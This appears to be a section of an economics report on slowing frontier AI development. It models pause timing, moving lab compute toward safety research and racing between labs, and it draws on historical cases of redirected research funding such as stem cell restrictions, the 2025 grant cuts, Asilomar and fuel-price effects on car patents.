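### When waiting adds more danger than it removes

In a short pause, an extra month removes a fraction m of the cumulative hazard still ahead, A, but adds w, the monthly danger of the model the lab is holding. The net reduction in hazard is therefore m × A − w. At the start of the takeoff period, with safety research at its usual rate, an extra month removes 0.0861 × 1.386, or 0.119, and adds 0.002.

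As models get stronger, w rises and A shrinks. In Gan's scenario, an extra month starts to do more harm than good at month 15.9 of 18. That turning point moves to month 16.7 if the freed compute goes to safety research, and to month 14.8 if all compute serves customers. A government that waited for unmistakable danger before ordering a pause could easily order it too late, because the model already in use would by then be a large part of the danger.

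Pausing at the start is best unless stronger models make safety research more productive and early results lose their value. If productivity tripled over the takeoff period and half of the early knowledge were lost, the best time to start a 12-month pause would be month 9.2. Even then, the timing matters little, since the pause leaves a risk of 27 percent instead of 30 percent.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2026) makes the more general case for speed. As Gan summarises it, faster technological development can lower cumulative risk when staying at the current level of technology is not safe. Suppose today's technology carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each month until a further advance removes it. The cumulative risk is 11 percent if the advance takes one year and 21 percent if it takes two. Any danger from the advance itself is the same in both cases if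 it does not depend on speed. The paper treats technology as a single quantity that can grow faster or slower, so its result covers postponement but not redirection.

Gan's model gives the same result under the assumption that safety research achieves nothing. Limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute then delays the end of the takeoff period by a year and raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring the lab to do its research with older models raises the probability by 16.8 points for the same maximum delay, because most of the extra time comes near the end of the period, when the models in use are most dangerous.

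In the model with extra safety compute, Gan finds that a small cut in capability research lowers the risk as long as safety research is at least 16 percent as productive as in the fitted scenario.

These results all assume that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because the final AI, if still under control, can help align its successors. Under that assumption, finishing takeoff early is worth a lot. If the final AI remained dangerous for years, the months a lab saved during takeoff would matter less, and the safety knowledge it had by the end would matter more.

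### Learning first and developing later

A regulator might want to promise to cap the danger in any month and to limit the delay so that a foreign rival does not catch up. Gan tests a cap of about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, together with a maximum delay of 12 months at every capability level.

A lab can keep both promises with a policy called "learn-then-replay". It first puts all of its compute into safety research for 12 months. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then follow its original full-speed path with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent. The other 87.5 percent stays in safety research until the takeoff period ends at month 30. The lab reaches every capability level exactly a year later than it would have at full speed, but with far more safety knowledge.

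This works only if safety research is productive enough. With no safety knowledge, the final model's danger from use alone would be about 57 times the cap. Getting it under the cap takes 5.8 halvings, each of which takes at least 2.9 months even with all compute in safety research. The total is at least 17.2 of the 30 months available, so no policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as in the fitted scenario. Learn-then-replay needs it to be at least 69 percent as productive, because the lab also has to spend some compute on development and stay under the cap while it takes new steps in capability. If half of the early knowledge were lost as models improved, the policy would need safety research to be more productive than in the fitted scenario.

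Under this policy, customers get no AI services for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the services' value over five years. The five-year loss is small only because services grow so much after the takeoff period. At the minimum productivity, the policy leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe.

A regulator who could rule out any productivity below the fitted value could choose a version that reduces services less. The lab would learn for 7.5 months, then give 21 percent of its compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. This would reduce services by 4.1 percent over five years, though still by about half in the first two years, and would also leave a risk of 8 percent.

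The alternative is to let the delay vary with how productive safety research is. Gan's monthly cap on danger, enforced by slowing development whenever the danger reaches it, causes a delay of 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A pause of fixed length or a fixed limit on capability compute causes the same delay however productive safety research is, so uncertainty about that productivity affects only the risk. Safety gates resemble the cap, so they could last much longer than their supporters expect if safety research turned out to be hard.

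### Redirecting compute without slowing down

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan compares taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capability research. In the main comparison, customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. This raises safety's share of compute from 5 to 14.8 percent throughout the period, keeps capability research at 50 percent, and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent.

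With better timing, the same sacrifice cuts the risk to 51 percent. The lab starts by giving safety research more than a third of its compute, then reduces that share in stages, returning to 5 percent when it is halfway up the capability range. Safety knowledge gained early protects against almost all of the later danger. Taking compute from customers early also sacrifices less, because the lab has fewer chips then and its models are less useful.

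This policy does not delay any level of capability. The lab moves compute to safety and knows more about safety at every level of capability, so research can shift toward safety without a slowdown. A slowdown barely helps at this level of sacrifice, since the best rule Gan found that also cuts capability research leaves a risk of 50.1 percent.

If safety compute came only from customers, and they gave up 69 percent of their services during the takeoff period, the risk would still be 30 percent. Also allowing cuts to capability research would lower the risk to 21 percent, or to 14.5 percent if customers could not use the compute freed when capability research ends.

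A lab should take compute for safety from capability research rather than from customers when the resulting delay does customers little harm. Moving one percentage point of compute from capability to safety reduces the danger by 25 percent more than taking it from customers, because it also gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But it delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months, so customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will free up when the period ends.

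If customers could use nearly all of the compute available after the takeoff period, they lose a lot by waiting for it, so the compute for safety research should come from their share now. If they could not use it, they lose little by waiting, and capability research should give up some compute too. In the main comparison, the threshold between these two cases is customers being able to use 63.5 percent of all compute after the takeoff period.

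The compute should also come from capability research if that research starts with more than 64 percent of the lab's total, however much compute customers could use later. At that level, giving up one percentage point slows the research little. Anthropic may already be in this position. From its accounts, Gan calculates that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. But that figure includes free users, internal use and some safety research, so capability research alone could be below 64 percent.

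Whether the redirected compute should come from capability research or from customer services is also sensitive to how services are valued. Gan assumes that the value of services rises with the square root of their quantity. If the value of extra services fell faster than this, the 63.5 percent threshold would rise to 240 percent, which no lab could reach, so the compute should always come from capability research. If it fell more slowly, the threshold would drop to 43 percent, and the compute should come from customer services in nearly every case. The finding that a lab can redirect compute without slowing down does not depend on this threshold.

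### When labs choose their own safety effort

In these models a regulator sets the split and the lab complies. A lab with rivals might choose a very different split. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer mutual restraint. The paper, which is mainly about states, rejects this account. It argues that racing is far more dangerous than its supporters admit and that each side can influence whether the other races.

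In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), each competing team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. A number e measures how much each team minds losing to a rival whose AI is safe, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

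When all teams can see each other's capability, the leader's best choice is

s = lead / e

up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would cut its own safety to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and e at 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and disaster follows with a probability of 70 percent. The effect of a slowdown then depends on which teams it slows:

| Slowdown | Leader's lead | Safety level it chooses | Risk of disaster |
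|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Leader loses 0.2 of capability | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Second team loses 0.2 (no other team close behind) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Every team loses 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 70% |

Slowing every team equally does not make any of them more careful, because their caution depends on the gap between them, which stays the same. Slowing only the leader makes the outcome more dangerous. A lab that pauses on its own and later rushes to stay ahead could therefore end up doing less safety work per unit of capability. Reducing rivalry works better than an equal slowdown. If e, the measure of rivalry, falls from 1 to 0.5 while the lead stays at 0.3, the leader's safety level doubles from 0.3 to 0.6.

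In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, an equal cut in computing power can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Below that size, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, while above it they race even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. A regulator would have to know which side of the critical size the industry was on before counting on a chip shortage to make labs more careful.

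### When labs choose their speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) puts three labs into the takeoff model. Each lab uses a fixed 5 percent of its compute for safety and chooses how to split the rest between capability research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, but a lab that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize.

In Gan's model, three labs bound by a rule that maximized their joint profit would accept another month of delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percent. A racing lab would require a reduction of 8.3 percent, 33 times as much, because it bears only part of the danger it creates and each month of delay worsens its chance of winning. The exact gap depends partly on how strong Gan assumed the competition to be. Gan chose that strength so that racing labs would spend 50 percent of their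 compute on capability research.

One lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. With all three racing, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent.

| Capability share of the lab that slows | Rivals' response | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three must |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The last row shows the pace that would maximise the labs' joint profit. If all the labs kept to it, the takeoff period would last 69 months. All the freed compute would serve customers and none would move to safety research, but the risk would still fall to 6 percent because safety knowledge would have almost four times as long to build up. With a maximum delay of 12 months, the best common rule still leaves a risk of 47 percent. Moving compute to safety research therefore matters much more in a short slowdown than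 in a long one.

Requiring more safety research leaves much more risk when labs' speed isn't also limited. In Gan's model, when every lab has to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, each raises its capability share from 50 to 75 percent, leaving nothing for customers, and the risk falls only to 53.6 percent. Better protection makes speed less dangerous, so the labs go faster, which offsets part of the benefit. Under a common speed rule, the same safety requirement leaves a risk of 4.1 percent. The model leaves income from customers out of the labs' calculations, which makes them too willing to drop their customers, so real labs would probably speed up less.

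More productive safety research has a similar effect. If it became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs would speed up in response, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent.

For this reason, Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to do little to slow development. In this voluntary agreement of September 2026, six AI and chip companies accepted safety controls and audits but no limit on how fast they develop. In the model, the race would slow to the common pace if every lab published all its capability findings immediately, since no lab could then get ahead. Real labs publish late and keep much of their research private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

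### When one lab's restraint brings its rival along

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one share for the whole takeoff period, so it cannot reward a rival for holding back or punish it for racing. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment in response to each other. Safety advances at a fixed rate g, between zero and the firms' top speed of one. Both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the more capable one is ahead of safety. Neither firm can raise g, so a slowdown in this model gives safety work more time but does not speed it up.

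A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. In the simplest case, the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, and two thresholds determine whether the firms race:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace from an equal start, because either would gain by racing.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and mutual restraint are stable.
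- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable, and racing at all times is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is 0.9, each firm will hold back if it expects the other to do the same, so this is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. But a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens will race too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm has a small lead over such a rival. It earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing at once, and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing, which gives up its lead for a short period of safety. If the rival would instead stop once it had caught up, the same slowdown leads to lasting restraint.

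Whether one lab's slowdown spreads therefore depends on its rival's next move and on how soon each can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard is in the middle range, firms may be unable to sustain restraint if they keep new models hidden for too long, because one could build a large lead before its rival noticed. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams choose only once, the danger instead grows as teams learn more about each other's capability. Openness helps when a lab can still respond to what it sees, but it can backfire if the lab learns only how much safety it must give up to win.

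Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Gan about how better safety research affects a race. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example lowers the thresholds from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, so the firms can sustain restraint at much lower levels of danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can grow safely as fast as safety advances, so faster safety research leaves less to gain by racing. Gan's model has no safe pace. Safety research only makes each level of capability less dangerous, and the labs respond by speeding up, which offsets part of that benefit.

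## What happened when research funding was cut, restricted or targeted

In the models so far, scientists and chips move freely to whatever pays best. Real scientists have skills, equipment and reputations tied to a subject, so they may stay where they are when the money moves, or go somewhere nobody planned. Governments have changed the terms of research funding often enough for economists to observe both. Most of the evidence comes from biology and medicine, and few of the policies were meant to promote safety research. Most cases can therefore show whether research effort moved and stayed there, but not whether the move made anything safer.

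### Stem cells: scientists kept the subject and changed funders

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998, and the work drew opposition because obtaining the cells destroyed embryos. In August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal money for research on cell lines that already existed, but not for creating or studying new ones. States, companies and private donors could still fund all of this research. The policy gave the field its first federal grants, but scientists had hoped for better terms. Mouse cells had also contaminated most of the approved lines.

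Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, tracked papers citing 16 core stem cell studies, counting those by US-based authors separately from the rest. They did the same for 51 core studies of RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. That field also took off in 1998 after an American breakthrough, but no funding rule singled it out. The comparison accounts for the global spread of science, which might have lowered the US share of both fields anyway.

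US output was about half the expected level in 2001, 59 percent below it in 2002 and 2003, and 29 percent below it from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically detectable, although the restriction stayed in force until 2009. Part of the early drop may reflect uncertainty rather than the rule itself, because the new administration had put pending grants on hold while it decided what to do.

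The best-funded scientists recovered first. Output at the 25 leading US universities fell by about a third on average but had nearly returned to the expected level after 2003. Output at other US institutions fell by 46 percent and had not fully recovered by 2007. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and kept its embryonic work physically separate from anything federally funded. By 2006, the institute had about $50 million in donor support. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001.

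Working around the restriction took effort that could have gone into research. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute told The Scientist, in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, that he was limiting his work in the field because using private money required fundraising and a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment. His account helps explain why the recovery took years, though it is only one scientist's experience.

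In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) concluded, more reassuringly, that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of US research. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells and compared the share of these papers from each group of countries with that group's share of two unrestricted fields.

| Where the authors worked | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
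|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with tight rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Furman and colleagues measured the delay and Vakili and colleagues measured where the field ended up. Only 42 of these papers appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so a bad start hardly affects a total that runs to 2010.

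State money helps explain the later growth. States provided $250 million for the field in 2007, and from about then publications rose sharply in the states that had funded it early and fell in those that never did. But state money can't have started the recovery, which began in 2004, because the first state to award research funds, New Jersey, did so in December 2005.

The countries with tight rules, shown in the last row of the table, typically restricted the research itself and not just one source of money for it. According to Furman and colleagues, Italy did not let scientists create embryonic stem cell lines or study existing ones, while Germany allowed research on existing lines but prohibited the creation of new ones. As a group, the countries with tight rules had less than half the share of this field that they had of the other two. This gap suggests that a legal prohibition is much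 harder to get round than the loss of one funder, although some of it may reflect a culture that would have discouraged the work anyway. The work also grew elsewhere. Interviewees in China, India and Brazil told the researcher Dominique McMahon that American reluctance had given them an opening.

It is less clear whether American scientists moved to adult or animal stem cells, which raised no such objection. Furman and colleagues thought this move so natural that they did not use those fields as their main comparison. If many scientists had moved, US work on other stem cells should have grown, and US embryonic work should have looked especially weak beside it. But measured against other stem cell work, the US shortfall was detectable only in 2002 and 2003, and it was smaller than when measured against RNA interference. The US share of papers on other stem cells also began to decline in 2003.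 This counts against a large shift but doesn't rule out a small one, because the citation method is poor at tracking scientists who move into unconnected fields.

On the first of the three tests, effort moved between funders, universities and countries much more than between subjects. On the third, most of the fall in US output was reversed before the policy ended. The closest parallel to safety knowledge in this case is a way to obtain equivalent cells without embryos. Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto found one in 2006 by reprogramming ordinary mouse cells, and in 2007 his group and Thomson's did the same with human cells. Neither study measured whether the restrictions brought this discovery forward, and a single discovery has no comparison group, so the fact that Japan also had tight rules is not enough to credit them.

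### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

Scientists may have gone to such trouble to keep their subject because changing it is hard. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how hard, using calls for research from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Scientists can ask the NIH to fund almost any project, but it also issues calls that set money aside for topics it wants studied. Myers compared the text of these calls with each scientist's earlier work and looked at who applied. If a scientist ignores a generous call on an unfamiliar topic and applies for a smaller one closer to their earlier work, that choice suggests how hard it is for them to switch.

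A larger pot of research money attracts more applicants, which lowers each one's chance of winning, so a simple count of applications understates how strongly scientists respond to funding. Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, reports that ignoring this competition severely biases the estimate. With the correction, the elasticity is about 0.1, meaning that a 10 percent increase in expected funding changes the similarity between a scientist's new and old work by about 1 percent.

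An earlier draft of the study estimated that shifting a scientist's direction by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, 2018). That implies initial funding of about $333,000 a year. The published abstract gives no dollar figure and says only that a small change requires a substantial amount of funding, so the $1 million is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

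Familiarity with a topic mattered far more than money in scientists' decisions to apply for funding. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that a call in the top percentile of similarity to a scientist's work affected applications roughly 100 times as much as one at the 80th percentile. Targeted funding therefore mostly attracts scientists whose work is already close to the topic.

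Myers found that scientists who won targeted grants significantly changed the direction of their research and that the change persisted. Targeted calls also produced at least as many publications as open ones, and they may have attracted enough additional productive scientists to offset their extra cost. These results apply to targeted calls at the scale the NIH used, and a much larger programme would have to recruit scientists whose work was further from the target topic.

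Taken literally, the draft's figure implies that moving 500 capability researchers one standard deviation toward safety would cost $500 million a year on top of their existing funding. The real figure may well be quite different. A capability researcher who trains language models on people's preferences may already have most of the skills for some alignment work, while interpretability or a mathematical approach to alignment could be much further from what they know. AI companies also pay far more than universities do, so it would take more money to attract their researchers away.

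Myers also measured what it takes to attract scientists who are free to continue their current work. A slowdown would make continuing less attractive. Suppose a researcher values capability work at 10, safety work at 7, and the trouble of switching at 5. Safety work is then worth 2, so the researcher needs a payment of more than 8 to switch. If a cap rules out the capability work, and the next-best option is a product job worth 6 after subtracting the trouble of switching, a payment of 4 makes safety work equally attractive. The restriction halves the payment needed in this example, but without any payment the researcher takes the product job.

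Switching costs also weaken Acemoglu's conclusion that research can return to its old mix once a temporary subsidy ends. Someone who has spent two years learning a new subject would go back only if the gain justified switching again. High switching costs therefore make redirection slow both to start and to reverse. A six-month pause might end before many people had moved, while a policy long enough to move them could still have effects after it ended.

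The design of a grant can affect how researchers work as well as what they study. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) presented a nationally representative sample of US academics with hypothetical grants of random size and length. Researchers said they would focus less on speed if given longer or larger grants, which suggests that some of the racing in science is competition for resources. Longer grants also increased their stated willingness to take risks, but only among tenured professors. The survey measured stated intentions rather than behavior, but its results give a reason to fund safety research for many years at a time.

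### When politics makes a topic risky

Scientists do change topics when staying with them becomes dangerous enough. In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China before relations between the two countries worsened. The US Department of Justice's China Initiative, aimed at economic espionage, had put such scientists under scrutiny. Li and colleagues matched 6,926 of them with 13,685 scientists who had similar earlier records but had collaborated only with other countries.

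After 2019, the scientists with Chinese collaborators received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than the comparison group. They also moved further from their usual topics, judging by the journals their new papers cited. This shift grew over time and appeared even in papers published before they had won any new grant, so new grants don't fully explain it. More of them also left research. By the end of 2021, 8 percent had stopped publishing, compared with 5 percent of the comparison group.

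Scientists who kept their old topics lost funding relative to similar scientists in the comparison group, while those who changed topics did about as well as their counterparts in federal funding. This doesn't show that changing topics protected them, because they chose whether to switch, and those who could adapt may have been better at winning grants anyway. In the most politically sensitive fields, such as nanotechnology and high-energy physics, scientists who switched lost even more.

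This case is the best evidence here that pressure can change what scientists study, because research effort clearly shifted. But it shifted toward whatever seemed safer for a career. Li and colleagues measured how far scientists moved away from their earlier work, and the pressure did not push them toward any particular subject. A slowdown that only made capability research legally or politically risky might likewise scatter researchers across other subjects.

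### The grant terminations of 2025

In 2025 the US government cancelled many existing grants, particularly those it associated with diversity, equity and inclusion. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) describes the effect on GenderMag, a project on making software more inclusive, which abruptly lost two grants from the National Science Foundation. The government also cancelled more than 1,500 other grants, worth over $1 billion. Private foundations were little help because too many researchers were asking them at once, and some researchers changed direction to support their students and keep publishing. The paper is an account by people in the field and does not report how many researchers moved or where they went.

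The stem cell case may not generalize to broader cuts. Embryonic stem cell research was a small field, so a few donors and states could replace much of the missing federal money. When a cut affects many fields at once, scientists compete for the same alternative funding, and fewer can carry on as before.

Changes in research topics are hard to measure because the cuts also changed how scientists described their work. In March 2025 the NIH told its officials to have "DEI language" removed from grants that did not support DEI activities. Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, followed 37,790 grants that continued through the change. Of the summaries that had contained at least one word on a government screening list, 40 percent lost all such words in a year, compared with less than 0.1 percent the year before.

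NIH software sorts grants into spending categories based on their text, so the official totals also changed. Xie and colleagues compared the summaries and categories with records outside the review's control, such as public registrations of clinical trials.

| What happened next | Summary unchanged | Summary stopped naming the group studied |
|---|---|---|
| Project stayed in the minority health category | 99.4% | 15.7% |
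| Linked trial stopped or was suspended | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Linked trial dropped the group from its entry criteria | 4.8% | 15.6% |
| Project registered a new trial naming the group | 6.2% | 6.4% |

The first row covers racial and ethnic minorities, while the others also include other groups the government had singled out. The trial records show much smaller changes than the spending category, which on its own would suggest that most of these projects had abandoned minority health. The differences in the second and third rows could be due to chance, though with numbers this small, real changes could also have gone undetected.

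Some research may well have changed. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had dropped a racial or ethnic group's name, and found that 49 had changed a stated aim, treatment or outcome, not just the wording. Xie and colleagues conclude that one can't tell from the edited documents whether the research itself changed. Their study follows grants that continued, so it can't show what researchers did after losing one. Norton, an NIH official, told Scientific American in *U.S. science is in chaos* that the cuts had "shut off" a whole line of research on structural racism. That could be true even if the trials that kept their funding changed little.

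It is therefore easy to misjudge whether effort moved, which was the first test in the opening section. In 2025 the funder itself asked for new labels, and the official count showed a shift even though the underlying work may not have changed. To find out whether an AI lab had redirected its research, an inspector would need evidence that the lab did not write for the inspector, such as logs of which experiments used its chips.

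### Two pauses made for safety

None of these policies was intended to give safety research time to catch up, but two pauses in biology were closer to that aim. Scientists called the first themselves in July 1974, when Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until someone had assessed the hazards. At the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975, scientists agreed to resume most of the work, with containment matched to the risk. In June 1976, the NIH turned this approach into rules for the research it funded.

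Some of the containment was biological, using bacteria so weakened that they were meant to die outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss's group at the University of Alabama in Birmingham engineered such a strain, and in 1976 the NIH certified it for experiments that NIH rules did not allow in ordinary bacteria. So at least some effort went into safety, and it gave researchers a tool before they began those riskier experiments. On the second test, this is the most encouraging case in the section.

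The timing suggests that the conditions for resuming research mattered more than the halt. The moratorium lasted about seven months, and much of the work on safer bacteria came after Asilomar, when scientists knew that certain experiments would depend on it. This arrangement resembles a safety gate, but its effect on the research is inferred from the order of events. The recollections of Berg and other participants can explain why they stopped, but estimating how much containment research the pause added would require comparing the field with a similar one that never paused.

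The second pause began in October 2014, when the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible between mammals. It also asked scientists with existing funding to stop voluntarily, and the NIH later exempted some projects. During the pause, the government commissioned a large study of risks and benefits and took advice on how to regulate the work. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the government adopted a new process for reviewing such experiments before funding them.

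The government used those three years to produce a risk assessment and a set of rules. People outside the paused laboratories did most of that work, much like the university researchers in the earlier calculation. The pause didn't require virologists to develop safer methods before resuming, or pay them to do so. Some may have done so anyway, while others may have waited or switched to other viruses. We can't tell from the dates alone which of these happened. A fair test would compare the affected scientists' publications over time with those of virologists whose work the pause did not affect.

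### From grant-funded scientists to AI companies

Most of the scientists in these cases chose their own subjects and depended on outside grants. Managers at a frontier AI company can assign researchers to a new project within a week and reallocate the company's chips even sooner. The researchers are paid while they learn the new subject, and they don't have to persuade a new panel of reviewers. AI agents now do part of the research, and they have no careers to protect. Redirecting research inside a lab should therefore cost much less than Myers's figure suggests, if the company wants to do it.

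The same flexibility makes redirection easier to undo. Scientists who won targeted NIH grants stayed with their new direction, perhaps partly because going back would have been hard. A lab that moved half its chips to safety research during a slowdown could move them back the day it ended. Myers's finding that redirection lasted in medical research is therefore weak evidence about AI companies, unless the slowdown has also changed what those companies are rewarded for or required to do.

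Frontier labs are also more like Harvard than like the universities that struggled after 2001. They have their own money and offices in several countries, so cutting public grants would hardly slow them. A rule on chips or on the research itself would be more like the legal prohibitions in Vakili and colleagues' constrained countries. Those prohibitions seem to have had a stronger effect, but they left more of the field to countries with looser rules.

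The academic evidence applies most directly to safety researchers outside the companies, many of whom depend on grants. Governments or foundations that wanted to use a slowdown to increase their number would pay prices close to Myers's to recruit from neighbouring fields. They would also need to start early. Stem cell scientists at the richest American universities needed about three years to replace one source of money with another, even though they were already working on the subject they wanted.

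## What happened when prices, rules or accidents made a technology costlier

Grants influence what academics study, but companies do most frontier AI research, and they choose projects largely by what they expect to earn. They may therefore react to a slowdown more like other companies whose technology became more expensive to use or harder to sell. Economists have measured such reactions best in the car industry.

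### Fuel prices and car makers

*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) tested whether expensive fuel moves research away from the internal combustion engine. It classed patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean, and patents on combustion engines as dirty. To leave out trivial inventions, it counted only those patented in Europe, Japan and the United States, which left 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty patents from 1978 to 2005.

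The study compares car makers that depend on different countries, where fuel prices differ largely because of taxes. Comparing years of high and low oil prices would mislead, because much else changed from year to year. The study measures each firm's exposure to a country's fuel prices by the share of its patents filed there between 1965 and 1985, before the period analysed. Suppose one maker filed 80 percent of its early patents in Germany and 20 percent in the United States, and another did the reverse. If fuel prices rise by 10 percent in Germany alone, the first maker faces a rise of about 8 percent and the second about 2 percent, leaving aside the extra weight the study gives to larger economies. If the first maker then increases its patenting of clean technology more than the second does, the fuel price is a likely reason.

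A 10 percent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 percent more clean patents a year later and about 6 percent fewer dirty ones. The effect on the total depended on the starting mix. In the 1980s the industry produced about 10 clean patents for every 100 dirty ones, so the same price rise would have added 1 clean patent and removed 6 dirty ones. By 2005 there were 60 clean patents for every 100 dirty ones, and the gain and the loss would have been about equal. Barbieri, who studied whether green inventions displaced others in the industry from 1982 to 2008, also found that higher fuel prices redirected patenting.

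Public concern about the climate might have raised both fuel taxes and clean research, making the tax look more effective than it was. But such concern should also have raised electricity prices, and firms produced fewer clean patents where electricity was expensive. The evidence is stronger for the fall in dirty patents than for the rise in clean ones, which under one alternative statistical method shrank to about 2 percent and could have been chance. When Aghion and colleagues used fuel taxes alone instead of the full fuel price, a 10 percent rise was associated with 4 percent more clean patents and 2 percent fewer dirty ones.

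Some of the dirty patents, labelled grey in the study, made combustion engines more efficient. They are the car industry's closest parallel to making an existing AI model safer without replacing it. Expensive fuel encourages inventors to make these engines more efficient, but also to abandon them altogether. Grey patents rose by an estimated 3 percent or so for a 10 percent increase in fuel prices, but this estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Combustion engine patents that did not improve efficiency fell by about 8 percent for the same increase.

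Surprisingly, government research subsidies had no detectable effect on clean patents. They were associated with slightly more grey patents, probably because most of the money was for energy efficiency. A general AI safety subsidy may likewise pay mostly for improvements to the existing kind of AI rather than produce a fundamentally safer kind.

The study also found path dependence. A firm with 10 percent more past clean patents produced about 3 percent more new ones, and a firm with 10 percent more past dirty patents produced about 6 percent more new dirty ones. Firms also produced 2.7 percent more clean patents when other companies in the countries where their inventors worked had 10 percent more of them.

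Aghion and colleagues simulated the industry beyond 2005. With fuel prices unchanged, the stock of clean knowledge didn't catch up with the dirty stock until well after 2030. A permanent price rise of 40 percent brought that forward to 2020, 15 years after the rise. When they held the effects of past research constant, the same rise had a much smaller effect. Path dependence therefore delays a change of direction at first, then speeds it up once clean knowledge accumulates.

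### How strongly three fields respond

In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu used these car data, and similar data on automation and medicine, to estimate the elasticity of substitution σ and the path dependence δ, the two numbers that govern the model described earlier.

The estimate of δ comes from comparing new research with the stock of old research. Suppose a firm's past patents become twice as dirty relative to clean, and nothing else changes. Its new patents would also become twice as dirty if δ were one, and would not change if δ were zero. At the estimated value for cars, 0.19, they would become about 14 percent dirtier. The estimate of σ then comes from how far research moves when an outside force makes one technology more profitable. That force is the price of fuel for cars, an ageing population that leaves fewer workers for manual tasks for automation, and the burden of each disease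 for medicine.

The next table gives the estimates from data in five-year periods. The last two columns show how far the ratio between two technologies would move, using these estimates in the earlier formula with the same cost shares (α = β = 0.8).

| Field | σ | δ | Fall in the ratio if one technology's resource doubles in price | Fall in the ratio if the other technology's inventions earn 10% more |
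|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, dirty and clean | 2.73 | 0.19 | 54% | 42% |
| Automation and other technology | 1.69 | 0.23 | 22% | 23% |
| Medical research, by disease | 1.10 | 0.07 | 2% | 11% |

σ varies widely between fields. Drivers can make the same trip in a petrol or an electric car, so a modest change in costs shifts a lot of research. Research on one disease is a poor substitute for research on another, so even doubling costs would hardly matter. A 1 percent rise in a disease's burden in a country raised research on it there by only 0.11 percent. Nobody has estimated σ for AI safety and capability. If they resemble diseases more than cars, making capability more expensive would barely redirect research, but paying more for safety results would still have some effect.

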